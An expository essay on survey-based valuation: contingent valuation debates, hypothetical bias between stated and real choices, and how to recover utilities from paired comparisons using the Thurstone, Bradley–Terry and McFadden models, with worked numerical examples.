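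Arrow and colleagues also proposed a way to rely less on absolute sums of money, because market researchers had found surveys better at estimating relative demand. The government would first set standard valuations for a few reference spills. Respondents to later surveys could say whether, compared with preventing a reference spill, they would pay much more, more, about the same, less or much less to prevent a new one. The valuations of the reference spills would provide the money scale for these graded comparisons.

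### Paying the same for 2,000 birds and 200,000

The panel's condition about the amount of damage was partly a response to an Exxon-funded study. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked people in shopping malls how much they would pay to stop migratory birds from dying in oil-filled ponds. One group read that the measures would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and another 200,000. Their average offers were $80, $78 and $88, so people offered only about 10% more to save a hundred times as many birds.

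Economists call this scope insensitivity. People might reasonably care less about each additional bird, but Arrow and colleagues found it hard to see why the first 2,000 would be worth so much and the next 198,000 almost nothing. One explanation is that respondents were paying for the "warm glow" of supporting a good cause, which doesn't depend on the number of birds. Another is that the questionnaire made the programmes look alike. It described 2,000 birds as "much less than 1%" of the population and 200,000 as "about 2%".

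The economists Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman made the broader case against survey values in *Contingent Valuation: Is Some Number Better than No Number?* (1994). They argued that people give answers like these because they have no settled money values for such goods, so a better questionnaire would not help. Respondents may instead be expressing approval, or guessing what would be good for the country. On this view, a survey figure is worse than none because it misleads courts and governments about what the public wants.

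Diamond and Hausman proposed a stricter test than asking whether people would pay more to protect more. Suppose one group would pay €30 to protect a first lake. Another group, told that it has already paid for the first, would pay €20 to add a second. A third group should then pay about €50 for both. This "adding-up" test allows the second lake to be worth less than the first, so diminishing value can't explain a failure. If the third group offers only €30, the stated value of the two lakes depends on whether the researcher asks about them together or separately.

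Michael Hanemann, a researcher on the Exxon Valdez survey, replied in *Valuing the Environment Through Contingent Valuation* (1994). He argued that the best-known examples of scope insensitivity, including the bird study, came from surveys with serious flaws. He also objected to dismissing answers because of people's motives, since economists do not usually ask why a person wants something before counting what she would pay for it.

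Hanemann's point about motives is only partly convincing. A person may really be willing to pay $80 for a warm glow, but if any good cause would produce the same glow, her $80 does not measure the value of the birds. His point about survey quality has more support. Richard Carson, who led the Exxon Valdez survey, reviewed the published tests in 1997 and found that people's answers did respond to scope in most of them. Johnston and colleagues now regard this as largely established. (One of them, Kevin Boyle, also worked on the bird study.)

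The adding-up test is harder to answer, because people can be willing to pay more for a larger good but still not by the right amount. Johnston and colleagues reply that the test assumes more about preferences than the basic axioms of choice do, and that people also fail such tests when they spend real money. In a 1997 experiment by Ian Bateman and colleagues, people valued vouchers for the parts of a restaurant meal at more in total than a voucher for the whole meal. Lades, Zawojska and colleagues (2022), in *Anomalies or Expected Behaviors*, find real-world parallels for many other oddities in survey answers. For example, shoppers give too little attention to taxes added at the till, much as survey respondents overlook attributes of the options.

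These parallels show that surveys are not uniquely flawed, but they don't establish that any particular dollar figure is correct. If people's value for two lakes depends on how a researcher groups them, a court still has to decide which figure to use. Carson answers that leaving out passive-use value also has a drawback, because it effectively sets that value at zero. Zero was surely wrong for the Exxon Valdez spill, but that doesn't establish how close $3 billion was to the right figure.

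### Giving people a reason to tell the truth

In *Incentive and Informational Properties of Preference Questions* (2007), Richard Carson and Theodore Groves argue that a person has a reason to answer a survey question carefully if she thinks her answer might affect a decision she cares about. They call such a question consequential. If she is sure that nobody will act on her answer, economic theory can't predict what she will say. Critics of surveys often say that people have no reason to answer hypothetical questions carefully, but on this account that depends on what respondents believe.

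People who have a reason to choose their answers carefully don't always have a reason to answer truthfully, but some questions give them one. Suppose protecting the wetland is worth €30 to someone, and she can vote for or against a programme that would cost her €20 in tax. Voting yes is in her interest because it makes her more likely to get something worth €30 for €20. If protecting the wetland were worth only €15 to her, voting no would be in her interest. In both cases she does best by answering truthfully, whatever she thinks other people will do. Economists call a question with this property incentive-compatible.

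Now suppose the researcher asks her for the most she would pay. If she thinks the tax will be €20 whatever she says, she can name a huge sum to make the programme more likely or, if she values the wetland at only €15, say zero to make it less likely. If she thinks the government will charge people what they offer, she has a reason to understate her value. Open-ended questions do attract many zeros and implausibly large sums, which fits this account, although Arrow and colleagues note that critics see the same pattern in charitable giving.

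Even a yes-or-no question loses its advantage if payment is voluntary. Someone who says she would donate €20 may encourage a charity to start a campaign, and she can still decide not to give. The same problem affects surveys about new products. A shopper who might like a new coffee has a reason to say she would buy it, because saying so makes the company more likely to sell it and doesn't commit her to buying it. The vote about the wetland avoids the problem because everyone has to pay the tax if the programme goes ahead.

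Adding options or questions can also weaken the incentive to answer truthfully. With three options, a respondent may choose her second favourite if she thinks her favourite has no chance, as voters do in elections. Some surveys ask a respondent who says yes to €20 whether she would also pay €40. Her second answer narrows the range of her possible values, but the question may make her think that the price is negotiable. The Exxon Valdez survey included such a follow-up, and Carson and colleagues explain that using both answers makes the estimate much more precise but biases it downwards.

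The theory shows when honesty is in a respondent's interest, but people may have other reasons for their answers. Someone may vote yes to please the interviewer, or vote no to a programme she values because she thinks the oil company should pay. The panel therefore wanted researchers to ask people to explain their votes. Still, Johnston and colleagues cite evidence that incentives matter. In one study, people revealed their preferences truthfully only if payment was binding and their answers had more than a slim chance of affecting the decision.

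### How researchers run these surveys now

By 2011 researchers had produced at least 7,500 stated-preference studies, on subjects from health care to transport. Johnston and colleagues still prefer the panel's yes-or-no vote for public goods, but allow other formats where a referendum would seem unrealistic. They no longer insist on face-to-face interviews, because internet surveys usually give similar values. They recommend testing a questionnaire on at least four to six focus groups and checking whether respondents believed their answers could matter. They also advise against accepting or rejecting a survey based on a single test.

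The answer to a single yes-or-no question contains very little information about willingness to pay, so researchers need large samples (Whitehead, Haab and colleagues, 2024, *A Meta-Analysis of Single-Bound Contingent Valuation*). Choice experiments get more information from each person by asking several questions, but this usually weakens the incentive to answer honestly. Many researchers accept this trade-off, and applied economics journals published 727 articles using choice experiments in 2020.

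Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say and what they do when the choice is real. Some researchers try to counter it by warning respondents about it before they answer. *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments*, by Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga, examined twelve studies that tested such warnings, and only three of the studies found that the warnings clearly worked.

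## Experiments that set stated choices against real ones

To measure hypothetical bias, researchers compare people's stated choices with the choices people make when the consequences are real. They usually divide participants into two groups at random. Both groups see the same good and answer the same question, but only one group has to pay. If the paying group offers an average of €4 for a bag of coffee and the other group offers an average of €6, the ratio of stated to real value is 1.5.

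Both groups need the same kind of question, because the format can change the answer. In a 1987 study with unusually large gaps, the paying group took part in an auction designed to make people reveal their values, while the other group named a sum. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) points out that the auction may have caused some of the gap. Other researchers asked the same people both the hypothetical and the real question. This removes chance differences between groups, but participants may repeat their first answer to avoid looking inconsistent.

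The "real" choices in these comparisons also vary in how realistic they are. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, reviewed tests that compared hypothetical choice experiments with something more realistic. In 39 cases this was another experiment, in which choices had at least some consequences. Only seven used records of people who did not know they were being studied. We therefore know more about how surveys compare with paid experiments than with ordinary shopping.

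### Buying yogurt, or saying so

Fitzgerald (2024), in *Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects*, reanalyses a 2021 experiment by Fang and colleagues. Participants could choose an original strawberry yogurt, a light one or neither. Each made the choice four times, at different prices. The researchers assigned participants at random to one of five groups:

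| How participants saw the yogurts | Hypothetical choice | Real choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Photos** | Group 1 | – |
| **Nutrition labels** | Group 2 | Group 3 |
| **Virtual-reality supermarket** | Group 4 | Group 5 |

Participants were 18 percentage points more likely to choose a yogurt when the choice was hypothetical than when they had to pay for it, with a margin of error of about 8 points. The comparison is imperfect because one hypothetical group saw photos and no paying group did.

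Fang and colleagues tested whether a virtual supermarket would reduce hypothetical bias, the gap between hypothetical and real choices, by making the survey feel more like shopping. In Fitzgerald's reanalysis, the gap was about 5 points larger in the virtual supermarket, but the margin of error was about 16 points, so the experiment can't rule out a useful reduction.

The 18 points measure how much more often people chose yogurt over keeping their money. They do not show whether people also changed their minds about which yogurt they preferred.

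### How large the bias is

List and Gallet (2001) pooled 29 experimental studies in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?* and found that people overstated their values by a factor of about three on average. The gap was smaller for private goods, such as food, than for public goods, such as a cleaner lake.

Murphy and colleagues found 59 studies that reported both stated and real values. They kept only the 28 that asked both groups the same kind of question about willingness to pay and got answers in money. These studies provided 83 comparisons, with ratios of stated to real value from 0.76 to 25.08. The mean ratio was 2.60, close to List and Gallet's result, but the median was only 1.35.

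A few extreme results can separate the two averages this much. For example, the ratios 1, 1.2, 1.35, 1.5 and 10 have a median of 1.35 and a mean of about 3. The median better describes a typical experiment, but someone who has only a survey can't tell whether it is typical or one of the few with a very large error.

Later analyses drew on more studies. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, analysed 131 studies, mainly to find what makes the bias larger or smaller. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, pooled 115 comparisons from 77 studies and found an average overstatement of 21%. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* reports an average ratio of hypothetical to real values of about two, based on 462 observations from 87 studies.

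The choice of goods probably explains much of the difference between the last two figures. Schmidt and Bijmolt included only consumer goods, which people are used to buying. The 87 studies used contingent valuation, a method developed mainly for public goods, such as a cleaner lake, which few people have ever had to value.

Researchers disagree about how the question's format affects overstatement. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that inferring values from choices among several products added about 10 percentage points to the overstatement, compared with asking about prices directly. Murphy and colleagues found less bias with choice-based questions. Part of the conflict comes from definitions, because Murphy and colleagues count a yes-or-no question about a single price as choice-based, while Schmidt and Bijmolt count it as direct. But Penn and Hu also associate choice experiments with less bias,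 so definitions may not explain the whole conflict.

When the same people answered both the hypothetical and the real question, bias was lower in Murphy and colleagues' data but higher in Schmidt and Bijmolt's. Murphy and colleagues warn that researchers have no theory of hypothetical bias to guide which factors they include in their models, and that the results change with the choice.

### Remedies

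Researchers call a warning about hypothetical bias "cheap talk", and it usually comes with an explanation and a request to answer as if the choice were real. Among the tests that Xhakollari and colleagues examined, the three clear successes compared a survey that included the warning with one that did not. People who read the warning stated lower values, but none of these comparisons showed what they would really have paid. A script that lowered the average answer from €6 to €2 would therefore look like a success even if the real value was €4.

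An experiment with apples by Moser and colleagues, one of the tests with mixed results, did include real choices. The cheap talk warning lowered stated values, but for most attributes the reduction was too small to distinguish from chance, and some bias remained. Haghani and colleagues also found, more widely, that cheap talk looks more successful in tests without real choices as a benchmark than in tests with them.

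The scripts also vary widely. Xhakollari and colleagues read the scripts from 172 articles and found that only about a tenth described the bias, explained it and discussed its consequences. Another tenth did none of these. We can therefore learn little about one script from the failure of another. The warning seems to work best on people who don't know the good well, perhaps because their values are less firm.

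Consequential wording applies Carson and Groves's argument by telling respondents that their answers may affect a decision. Haghani and colleagues describe a 2010 study by Barrage and Lee in which answers to a question worded this way were statistically indistinguishable from real choices. Penn and Hu also found that such wording reduces bias. But a researcher can't honestly use it if the answers won't affect any decision.

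Certainty scales correct the answers afterwards. Respondents say how sure they are, and the researcher counts an unsure "yes" as a "no". In a 1997 study by Champ and colleagues, more people promised a donation than gave one, but the difference was no longer significant when the researchers counted only the promises people were very certain about.

It is hard to know how certain people must be before their stated choice should count. Suppose 60 out of 100 people say they would buy a coffee, but only 40 out of 100 do in a group that has to pay. If 41 of the 60 rate their certainty at 8 or more out of 10, counting only those 41 nearly matches the paying group. A cut-off of 7 or 9 would give a different result, and without a paying group the researcher would not know which to use. Haghani and colleagues report that there is no agreed method for correcting for uncertainty in choice experiments,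 and that a poor one can make the bias worse. In one study of flood protection, the correction raised the estimated willingness to pay.

Other remedies appeal to honesty. Some researchers ask respondents to swear an oath to answer truthfully. Others use honesty priming, in which respondents first unscramble sentences containing words like "sincere". Priming eliminated the bias in one food experiment but had little or no effect in a study of environmental policy.

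Haghani and colleagues conclude that remedies, including oaths, generally reduce hypothetical bias, and they recommend using at least one in every choice experiment. Penn and Hu's results support cheap talk, consequential wording and certainty scales. Some bias may remain even when a remedy reduces it, and roughly half of the tests that Haghani and colleagues reviewed had no benchmark from real choices against which to measure the remainder.

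### Wrong amounts and wrong orders

A survey can be wrong about how much people would pay for goods and still rank the goods correctly. Suppose people would really pay €4 for coffee, €3 for tea and €2 for cocoa, but say they would pay €8, €5 and €3. The stated amounts are all too high but in the right order, so a company could use them to find out which drink is most popular, but not to set a price.

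Kassas, Palma and Zhang (2016), in *Preference Inconsistencies of a Rational Decision Maker*, looked only at the order of preferences. They asked 202 grocery shoppers to rank seven fruit products (six pomegranate products and a pineapple), leaving out any they would not consider buying, and to bid for the same products in an auction. The shoppers did this four times, including before and after tasting the fruit, and the experimenters then selected one product from one round at random for sale.

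The ten highest bidders had to buy the product at the price of the eleventh-highest bid. Suppose the pineapple is worth $3 to a shopper. Bidding more could make her pay over $3 for it, and bidding less could make her miss a chance to buy it for under $3. She does best to bid $3, because her bid determines whether she buys but not the price.

The researchers then turned each shopper's bids into ranks, so bids of $4, $2.60 and $2.50 became first, second and third. The auction and the direct ranking gave similar results for the shoppers' favourites but differed for products in the middle. Results for the least-liked products were mixed.

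Kassas and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to identify a favourite than to rank products they feel only mildly about. The sizes of the bids may matter too. If someone values two products at $2.60 and $2.50, a ten-cent change in one bid is enough to make them equal, but it would not displace a favourite worth $4. Some of the pattern may also be statistical, because the tests that included more ranks had more data, which makes differences easier to detect.

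Kassas and colleagues call both tasks non-hypothetical, but by their account only the auction determined who bought what. The tasks also differed in other ways. For instance, shoppers could bid the same amount for two products but could not give them the same rank. The experiment therefore shows that two methods can order products differently, but it doesn't show that payment caused the difference.

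Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, used Swiss citizenship votes as their benchmark. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held secret ballots on whether to grant citizenship to individual immigrants. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant's origin, age, education and other characteristics. Origin mattered most. Voters were 15–19 percentage points more likely to reject applicants from Turkey or the former Yugoslavia than otherwise similar applicants from the Netherlands.

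In 2014 the researchers surveyed 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities about invented applicants with the same kinds of attributes. The best of several survey designs showed two applicants side by side in a table and asked respondents to accept or reject each. It reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants almost exactly, and its estimates of 21 attribute effects were within 2 percentage points of the real ones on average.

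Most of the real effects were close to zero, so that average is less impressive than it sounds. A design that described one applicant at a time in a short paragraph was off by only 4 points on average, yet it failed to detect the penalty for origin. The correlation between predictions from the survey and predictions from the real votes separates the designs better, at 0.75 for the best design and 0.44 for the single paragraph.

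The single paragraph looked most like the leaflets but was less accurate than the best design, so resemblance to the real task did not explain accuracy. Hainmueller and colleagues think that seeing two applicants together made people pay more attention. In the single-paragraph design, 72% of respondents accepted every applicant they saw, compared with 56% in the best design. Making respondents pick one of the two applicants was somewhat less accurate than letting them judge both, and it greatly overstated the advantage of applicants born in Switzerland.

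Even the best design overestimated the level of support. It predicted that voters would reject 21% of the real applicants, but they had actually rejected 37%. The survey took place more than ten years after the votes, though the researchers cite evidence that attitudes to immigration had changed little.

Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, found almost the reverse. They sent 3,002 fictitious applications to German employers advertising apprenticeships. Eight weeks later they invited the same employers to assess similar applicants in a survey, and 480 completed it. Employers invited 54% of the applicants they thought were real and 59% of those in the survey, so the survey nearly matched the overall invitation rate.

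But the survey did not show what influenced employers' real decisions. A Turkish name reduced an applicant's chance of a real invitation by 7 percentage points but made almost no difference in the survey. Employers may have been reluctant to admit to discrimination, but this can't be the whole explanation, because they also penalised university dropouts by 5 points in the survey but not in real applications. The survey results matched real decisions no better among employers who took more time over the survey or who seemed less concerned with making a good impression.

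A survey can therefore get the overall rate right but misidentify what drives people's choices, or the reverse, so accuracy on one is not evidence of accuracy on the other. It is less clear why the Swiss survey succeeded where the German one failed, since both dealt with discrimination and were carefully designed to imitate the real decision.

### When the bias is in an effect

Fitzgerald similarly distinguishes experiments that measure a level, such as how many people would buy a coffee, from those that measure an effect, such as how many more would buy it if it had an organic label. The usual measure of hypothetical bias is the average difference between hypothetical and real choices, which is right for a level but can mislead for an effect.

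Suppose half of the participants see the label, and the following percentages choose the coffee:

| | No label | Label | Average | Effect of label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Real choices** | 40% | 50% | 45% | 10 points |
| **Survey A** | 60% | 70% | 65% | 10 points |
| **Survey B** | 30% | 60% | 45% | 30 points |

Survey A's estimate of the label's effect is exactly right, even though the survey has a bias of 20 points by the usual measure. Survey B has no bias by that measure, but its estimate of the effect is three times the true size.

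In general, let D be 1 for participants who see the label and 0 for the others, and let S be 1 for hypothetical choices and 0 for real ones. The percentage who choose the coffee is

Y = a + b₁D + b₂S + b₃DS.

The effect of the label is b₁ when choices are real and b₁ + b₃ when they are hypothetical, so the bias in the effect is b₃. The usual measure is instead b₂ plus b₃ times the share of participants who see the label. In survey B, b₂ is −10 and b₃ is 20, so the usual measure is −10 + 0.5 × 20 = 0. To find b₃, a researcher has to vary both the label and whether the choices are real.

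Fitzgerald reanalysed three experiments that varied both whether the choice was hypothetical and a second condition. In one, participants divided €5 between themselves and someone else, and the money started in either their own envelope or the other person's. Participants gave away about 9 percentage points more of the money when the choice was hypothetical. The effect on giving of starting the money in the participant's own envelope was about 9.5 points lower when the choice was hypothetical. The two biases had opposite signs, but the margin of error on the second was about 10 points, so it could be zero.

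The algebra shows that the two biases can differ. The three experiments are weaker evidence of how much they differ in practice, because none found a bias in an effect that was statistically distinguishable from zero. Fitzgerald notes that such biases are hard to detect. Finding a bias half the size of the effect takes about eight times as many observations as finding the effect itself.

A clearer example is a 2024 vaccination study by Campos-Mercade and colleagues, which Fitzgerald also cites. People who said they would get vaccinated were much more likely to do so. But a donation-based incentive made people less willing to say they would get vaccinated and more likely to do it. Anyone who relied on the survey would have rejected an incentive that increased vaccination.

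### What survives if people overstate everything equally

One kind of hypothetical bias would do no harm to comparisons between goods. If someone overstates the value of every good by the same factor, the factor cancels when we divide one value by another. The table compares this with two other kinds of error:

| | Coffee | Tea | Coffee ÷ tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real value** | €4 | €2 | 2 |
| **Both 1.5 times too high** | €6 | €3 | 2 |
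| **Both €2 too high** | €6 | €4 | 1.5 |
| **Coffee 1.25 times too high, tea 3 times** | €5 | €6 | 0.83 |

If a respondent overstates the values of coffee and tea by a common factor of 1.5, coffee is still worth twice as much as tea, but the survey wrongly predicts that she would buy coffee at €5. The ratio between the goods stays the same, while the ratio of each good to money changes. If she instead overstates both values by the same sum, their order stays the same but their ratio changes. If she overstates them by different factors, even their order can reverse.

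A common factor would also leave a pairwise comparison matrix unchanged, as long as every item in it is a good. If one item were a sum of money or the option to buy nothing, the bias would affect every comparison with that item. In the yogurt experiment, the bias appeared in the option to buy nothing.

The evidence does not support a single factor for all goods. Schmidt and Bijmolt found more overstatement for expensive products and for specialty goods, which people make a special effort to find. In Murphy and colleagues' simplest model, a stated value of $7.18 corresponds to a real value of $3.89, and a stated value of $26.55 to a real one of $10.24. The second good looks 3.7 times as valuable as the first in a survey, but is really only 2.6 times as valuable. (The paper also gives ratios of stated to real value of about 1 at $10 and 2 at $32.50. The model's published coefficients imply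 about 2.0 and 2.7, but on either set of figures the ratio rises with the stated value.)

Some of this rise may be an artefact. A stated value that is too high by chance also has a higher ratio to the real value, so the ratio would tend to rise with the stated value even if the true factor were constant.

An overstatement that grows steadily with value would exaggerate the ratios between goods but not change their order. The order is more likely to change if people overstate the value of some kinds of goods more than others. If they overstate the value of a cleaner lake threefold and the value of coffee by a fifth, a survey could rank the lake above a year's supply of coffee when they would really pay more for the coffee.

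Murphy and colleagues mention one result that looks more favourable. In 1996, Carson and others compared survey values with values inferred from behaviour and found a correlation of 0.89. But when goods range from cheap to very expensive, the correlation can be high even if the ratio between the two values varies a good deal from one good to the next.

The assumption that a person overstates all her values by a common factor is most plausible for similar goods at similar prices, such as several brands of coffee. Even there it remains an assumption, because the meta-analyses compare average answers from different studies and can't test it for any one person. Stated answers are more reliable for the order of such goods than for the ratios between their values, except where two goods are nearly tied, as the middle ranks in the fruit experiment suggest.

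## Utilities from repeated choices between two items

If a shopper picks coffee over tea once, we learn which she prefers but not by how much. If she faces the same choice ten times, she may sometimes pick tea, and how often she does is evidence of how strongly she prefers coffee. People are inconsistent enough for this to be useful. *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) cites evidence that people's choices between gambles are only about 75–85% consistent.

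### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

The psychologist Louis Thurstone turned this idea into a method of measurement in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). He wanted to measure things that no instrument can, like the quality of handwriting. A judge who compares the same two specimens on different days sometimes changes her mind, and Thurstone inferred that the impression each specimen makes on her varies. He placed each specimen on the scale at its most common impression, and assumed that the judge prefers whichever specimen makes the better impression at the time.

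If two specimens are far apart on the scale, the worse one will rarely win. To convert the share of wins into a distance, Thurstone spaced the scale so that the impressions of each specimen follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Let S₁ and S₂ be the positions of two specimens, σ₁ and σ₂ the standard deviations of their impressions, and r the correlation between those impressions. Then

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂),

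where x₁₂ is the point on a standard bell curve that matches the share of comparisons specimen 1 wins. It is 0 for a share of 50%, 0.52 for 70% and 0.84 for 80%.

This equation has too many unknowns to solve if every pair has its own correlation. Thurstone therefore described five cases with different simplifying assumptions. In the simplest, Case V, the impressions of all specimens vary independently and have the same standard deviation. With that standard deviation as the unit, the equation becomes S₁ − S₂ = 1.414 x₁₂, so a specimen that beats another 70% of the time is 0.74 units better.

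The law is meant for one judge who makes each comparison many times. Thurstone also allowed a group of judges who each make every comparison once, as long as the group was not "split in some curious way". *The Measurement of Value* describes how he later applied the law to social values by measuring how serious people consider different offences.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry suggested a simpler formula, which dates back to at least 1929, according to Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*. Each item i has a positive strength γᵢ, and a person chooses i over j with probability γᵢ/(γᵢ + γⱼ). If we define an item's utility as the logarithm of its strength, uᵢ = ln γᵢ, the formula becomes

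P(i over j) = 1/(1 + e^−(uᵢ − uⱼ)).

When two items have equal utility, each is chosen half the time. An item with 1 more unit of utility than the other is chosen 73% of the time, and an item with 2 more units is chosen 88% of the time.

The formula also follows from a random utility model, in which an item's utility on a given occasion is a fixed part plus a random error. The errors have to be independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a slightly lopsided bell curve. Suppose item i has d more units of fixed utility than item j. If the error on i is x, i is chosen when the error on j is below x + d, which has probability exp(−e^−(x + d)). Averaging this probability over the distribution of x gives 1/(1 + e^−d), the Bradley–Terry formula.

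*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* collects many other arguments for the formula and adds a proof that, under plausible constraints, it is the simplest model of its kind by one measure. That is a reason to try it first, but not evidence that people choose this way.

### A worked example

Suppose a shopper tastes three coffees, two at a time, and chooses between each pair ten times. The table shows how often the coffee in each row beat the coffee in each column:

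| | A | B | C | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| **B** | 3 | – | 7 | 10 |
| **C** | 2 | 3 | – | 5 |

No utilities reproduce these counts exactly. In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that A beats C equal the odds that A beats B times the odds that B beats C. If both of those are 7 to 3, A should beat C with odds of 49 to 9, or 84% of the time. She chose A over C 80% of the time.

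The usual solution is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the utilities that make the observed choices as probable as possible. If p(AB) is the probability that A beats B, and we treat the 30 choices as independent, their joint probability is

p(AB)⁷ p(BA)³ × p(BC)⁷ p(CB)³ × p(AC)⁸ p(CA)².

Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero for each utility gives three equations:

10 p(AB) + 10 p(AC) = 15

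10 p(BA) + 10 p(BC) = 10

10 p(CA) + 10 p(CB) = 5

On the left is the number of wins the model predicts for each coffee, and on the right is the number it actually had. We can set the utility of B to 0. The second equation then requires C to be as far below B as A is above it. If A has strength g, C has strength 1/g, and the first equation becomes

g/(1 + g) + g²/(1 + g²) = 1.5,

which simplifies to g³ − g² − g − 3 = 0. The solution is g ≈ 2.13, and its logarithm is 0.76. The utilities of A, B and C are therefore about 0.76, 0 and −0.76.

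| | Observed | Fitted |
|---|---|---|
| **A over B** | 70% | 68% |
| **B over C** | 70% | 68% |
| **A over C** | 80% | 82% |

The fit is close, but thirty choices are too few to estimate the utilities precisely. The gap of 0.76 between A and B has a standard error of about 0.57, so we can't even be confident that she prefers A to B. Halving the standard error would take four times as many choices.

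With more items, a computer can solve the equations by repeated adjustment. The method Hunter describes starts with any positive strengths, then repeatedly replaces each item's strength with its total wins divided by the sum, over the other items, of N/(γᵢ + γⱼ), where N is the number of times the two items were compared. If all three coffees start with a strength of 1, A is 1.5 times as strong as B after one round, 1.78 times after two and 1.94 times after three, and the ratio converges to 2.13.

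### Why some inconsistency is necessary

The equations do not always have exactly one solution. If people never choose between an item in one group and an item in another, we have no basis for comparing utilities across the two groups. If they do but always choose the item from the same group, we can always make the observed choices more probable by raising that group's utilities further. Hunter credits the mathematician Lester Ford with the condition that rules out both problems. However we divide the items into two groups, each group must contain an item that was chosen at least once over an item in the other. If this condition holds, the equations have exactly one solution after we set the zero point.

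An item can have a finite utility without beating every other item. In the earlier table of city trips, Amsterdam never beat Cardiff in thirty comparisons, but it beat Bangkok three times and Bangkok beat Cardiff seven times, which is enough to give Amsterdam a finite utility.

Ford's condition requires a chain of wins from each item to every other, so choices that satisfy it always contradict each other somewhere. Perfectly consistent choices therefore fail it. Suppose the shopper had chosen A over B, B over C and A over C all ten times. If the utilities of neighbouring coffees were 1 unit apart, the probability of those 30 choices would be about 0.05%. At 5 units apart it would be 87%, and at 10 units 99.9%. The probability keeps rising as the gaps grow, so no finite gaps fit best, and her choices show only the order of the coffees.

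A researcher can force an answer by limiting how large the utilities may be. The choices would still determine their order, but the overall size of the gaps between them would depend mostly on the limit.

### What sets the zero and the unit

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between utilities, so adding 5 to every utility doesn't change the predicted choice probabilities. As on any interval scale, ratios of utilities are meaningless. Ratios of strengths are meaningful, but a strength of 2.13 for A and 1 for B means only that A is chosen 2.13 times for each time B is chosen.

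The unit comes from the size of the errors. If errors have a spread of σ, the formula becomes

P(i over j) = 1/(1 + e^−(uᵢ − uⱼ)/σ),

and doubling both the utilities and σ leaves every probability the same. Chen and Liu point out that choices alone cannot separate the two. Setting σ to 1, as the worked example did, measures utility in units of error.

Fitted utility gaps are hard to compare between people because they depend on both the strength of a preference and the amount of random error in the choices. If one shopper picks coffee over tea 73% of the time and another picks it 88% of the time, the fitted gaps are 1 and 2. The second shopper may like coffee more, or may just have been paying more attention. If the error size is the same across one person's choices, it cancels out when we compare their gaps, so we can still say that one gap is twice another.

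### McFadden's extension to attributes

The economist Daniel McFadden began working on this kind of model in 1965, when a graduate student asked him for help with data on where California's highway department chose to build freeways. In ACCESS Magazine, he credits Thurstone, Jacob Marschak and Duncan Luce with the psychological ideas he built on.

McFadden calculated utilities from attributes such as price and travel time, instead of giving each option its own utility. Suppose a coffee's utility is 1 if it is organic and 0 otherwise, minus 0.5 for each euro it costs. Organic coffee at €5 has a utility of −1.5 and ordinary coffee at €4 has −2, so the organic coffee is chosen 62% of the time. The organic label is worth €2, because it adds as much utility as a €2 price cut. Unlike the utilities, this money value does not depend on the size of the errors, since σ scales the weights on the label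 and the price equally. Most discrete choice experiments estimate willingness to pay this way. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bradley Terry model* describes a similar extension, in which the logarithm of an item's strength is a weighted sum of its attributes.

A model based on attributes can make predictions about options that nobody has chosen yet. McFadden tested this before the Bay Area Rapid Transit system opened around San Francisco. The official forecast was that 15% of travellers would use it, but his model predicted 6.3%, according to the economics website Econlib. The actual share was about 6.2%. Some of that accuracy was probably luck, since this was a single forecast, but the official forecast was more than twice the actual share.

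The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000) explains that psychologists had treated each person's choices as random. McFadden instead assumed that each person picks the option with the highest utility, and that the error represents things the analyst can't observe. A 70% share for A can then mean that seven out of ten similar people always choose A and the other three always choose B. In that case, the fitted gap describes the population and doesn't measure how strongly any one person prefers A or B.

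### Where the assumptions fail

Thurstone already doubted that errors are always independent. A judge in a generous mood may think better of both specimens, which makes their errors positively correlated. Contrast can make the errors negatively correlated, because a good specimen makes the one beside it look worse.

How often someone chooses one item over another depends on how easy the two are to compare, as well as on how much she cares about the difference. Suppose a shopper chooses between two holidays that are identical except that one includes a free breakfast. Anything that makes one holiday seem more attractive does the same for the other, so the errors in her judgments of them are highly correlated. She will almost always choose the one with breakfast, even if breakfast matters little to her. In Thurstone's equation with standard deviations of 1 and a utility gap of 0.4, the item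 with the higher utility is chosen 61% of the time if the errors are independent and 98% of the time if their correlation is 0.98. A researcher who assumed independence would wrongly conclude that the shopper valued breakfast a great deal.

The model also assumes that each item has one utility, whatever it is compared with. Suppose A beats B 7–3, B beats C 7–3 and C beats A 7–3. Each item has ten wins, so the fitted utilities are equal and the model predicts an even split for every pair. From the utilities alone, we would conclude that the person is indifferent, even though she has a clear preference within each pair. The cycle shows up only if we compare the fitted shares with the observed ones. Experiments on transitivity test whether such cycles are real or just errors.

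A divided group can also produce equal utilities. If half of the group always chooses coffee and the other half always chooses tea, the two drinks get the same utility, even though nobody is indifferent between them.

When there are more than two options, McFadden's basic model gives each a probability proportional to e^u, where u is the option's utility. The ratio between the probabilities of two options then doesn't depend on what else is available, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Luce derived the formula from this property, according to Rodríguez's lecture notes on the model.

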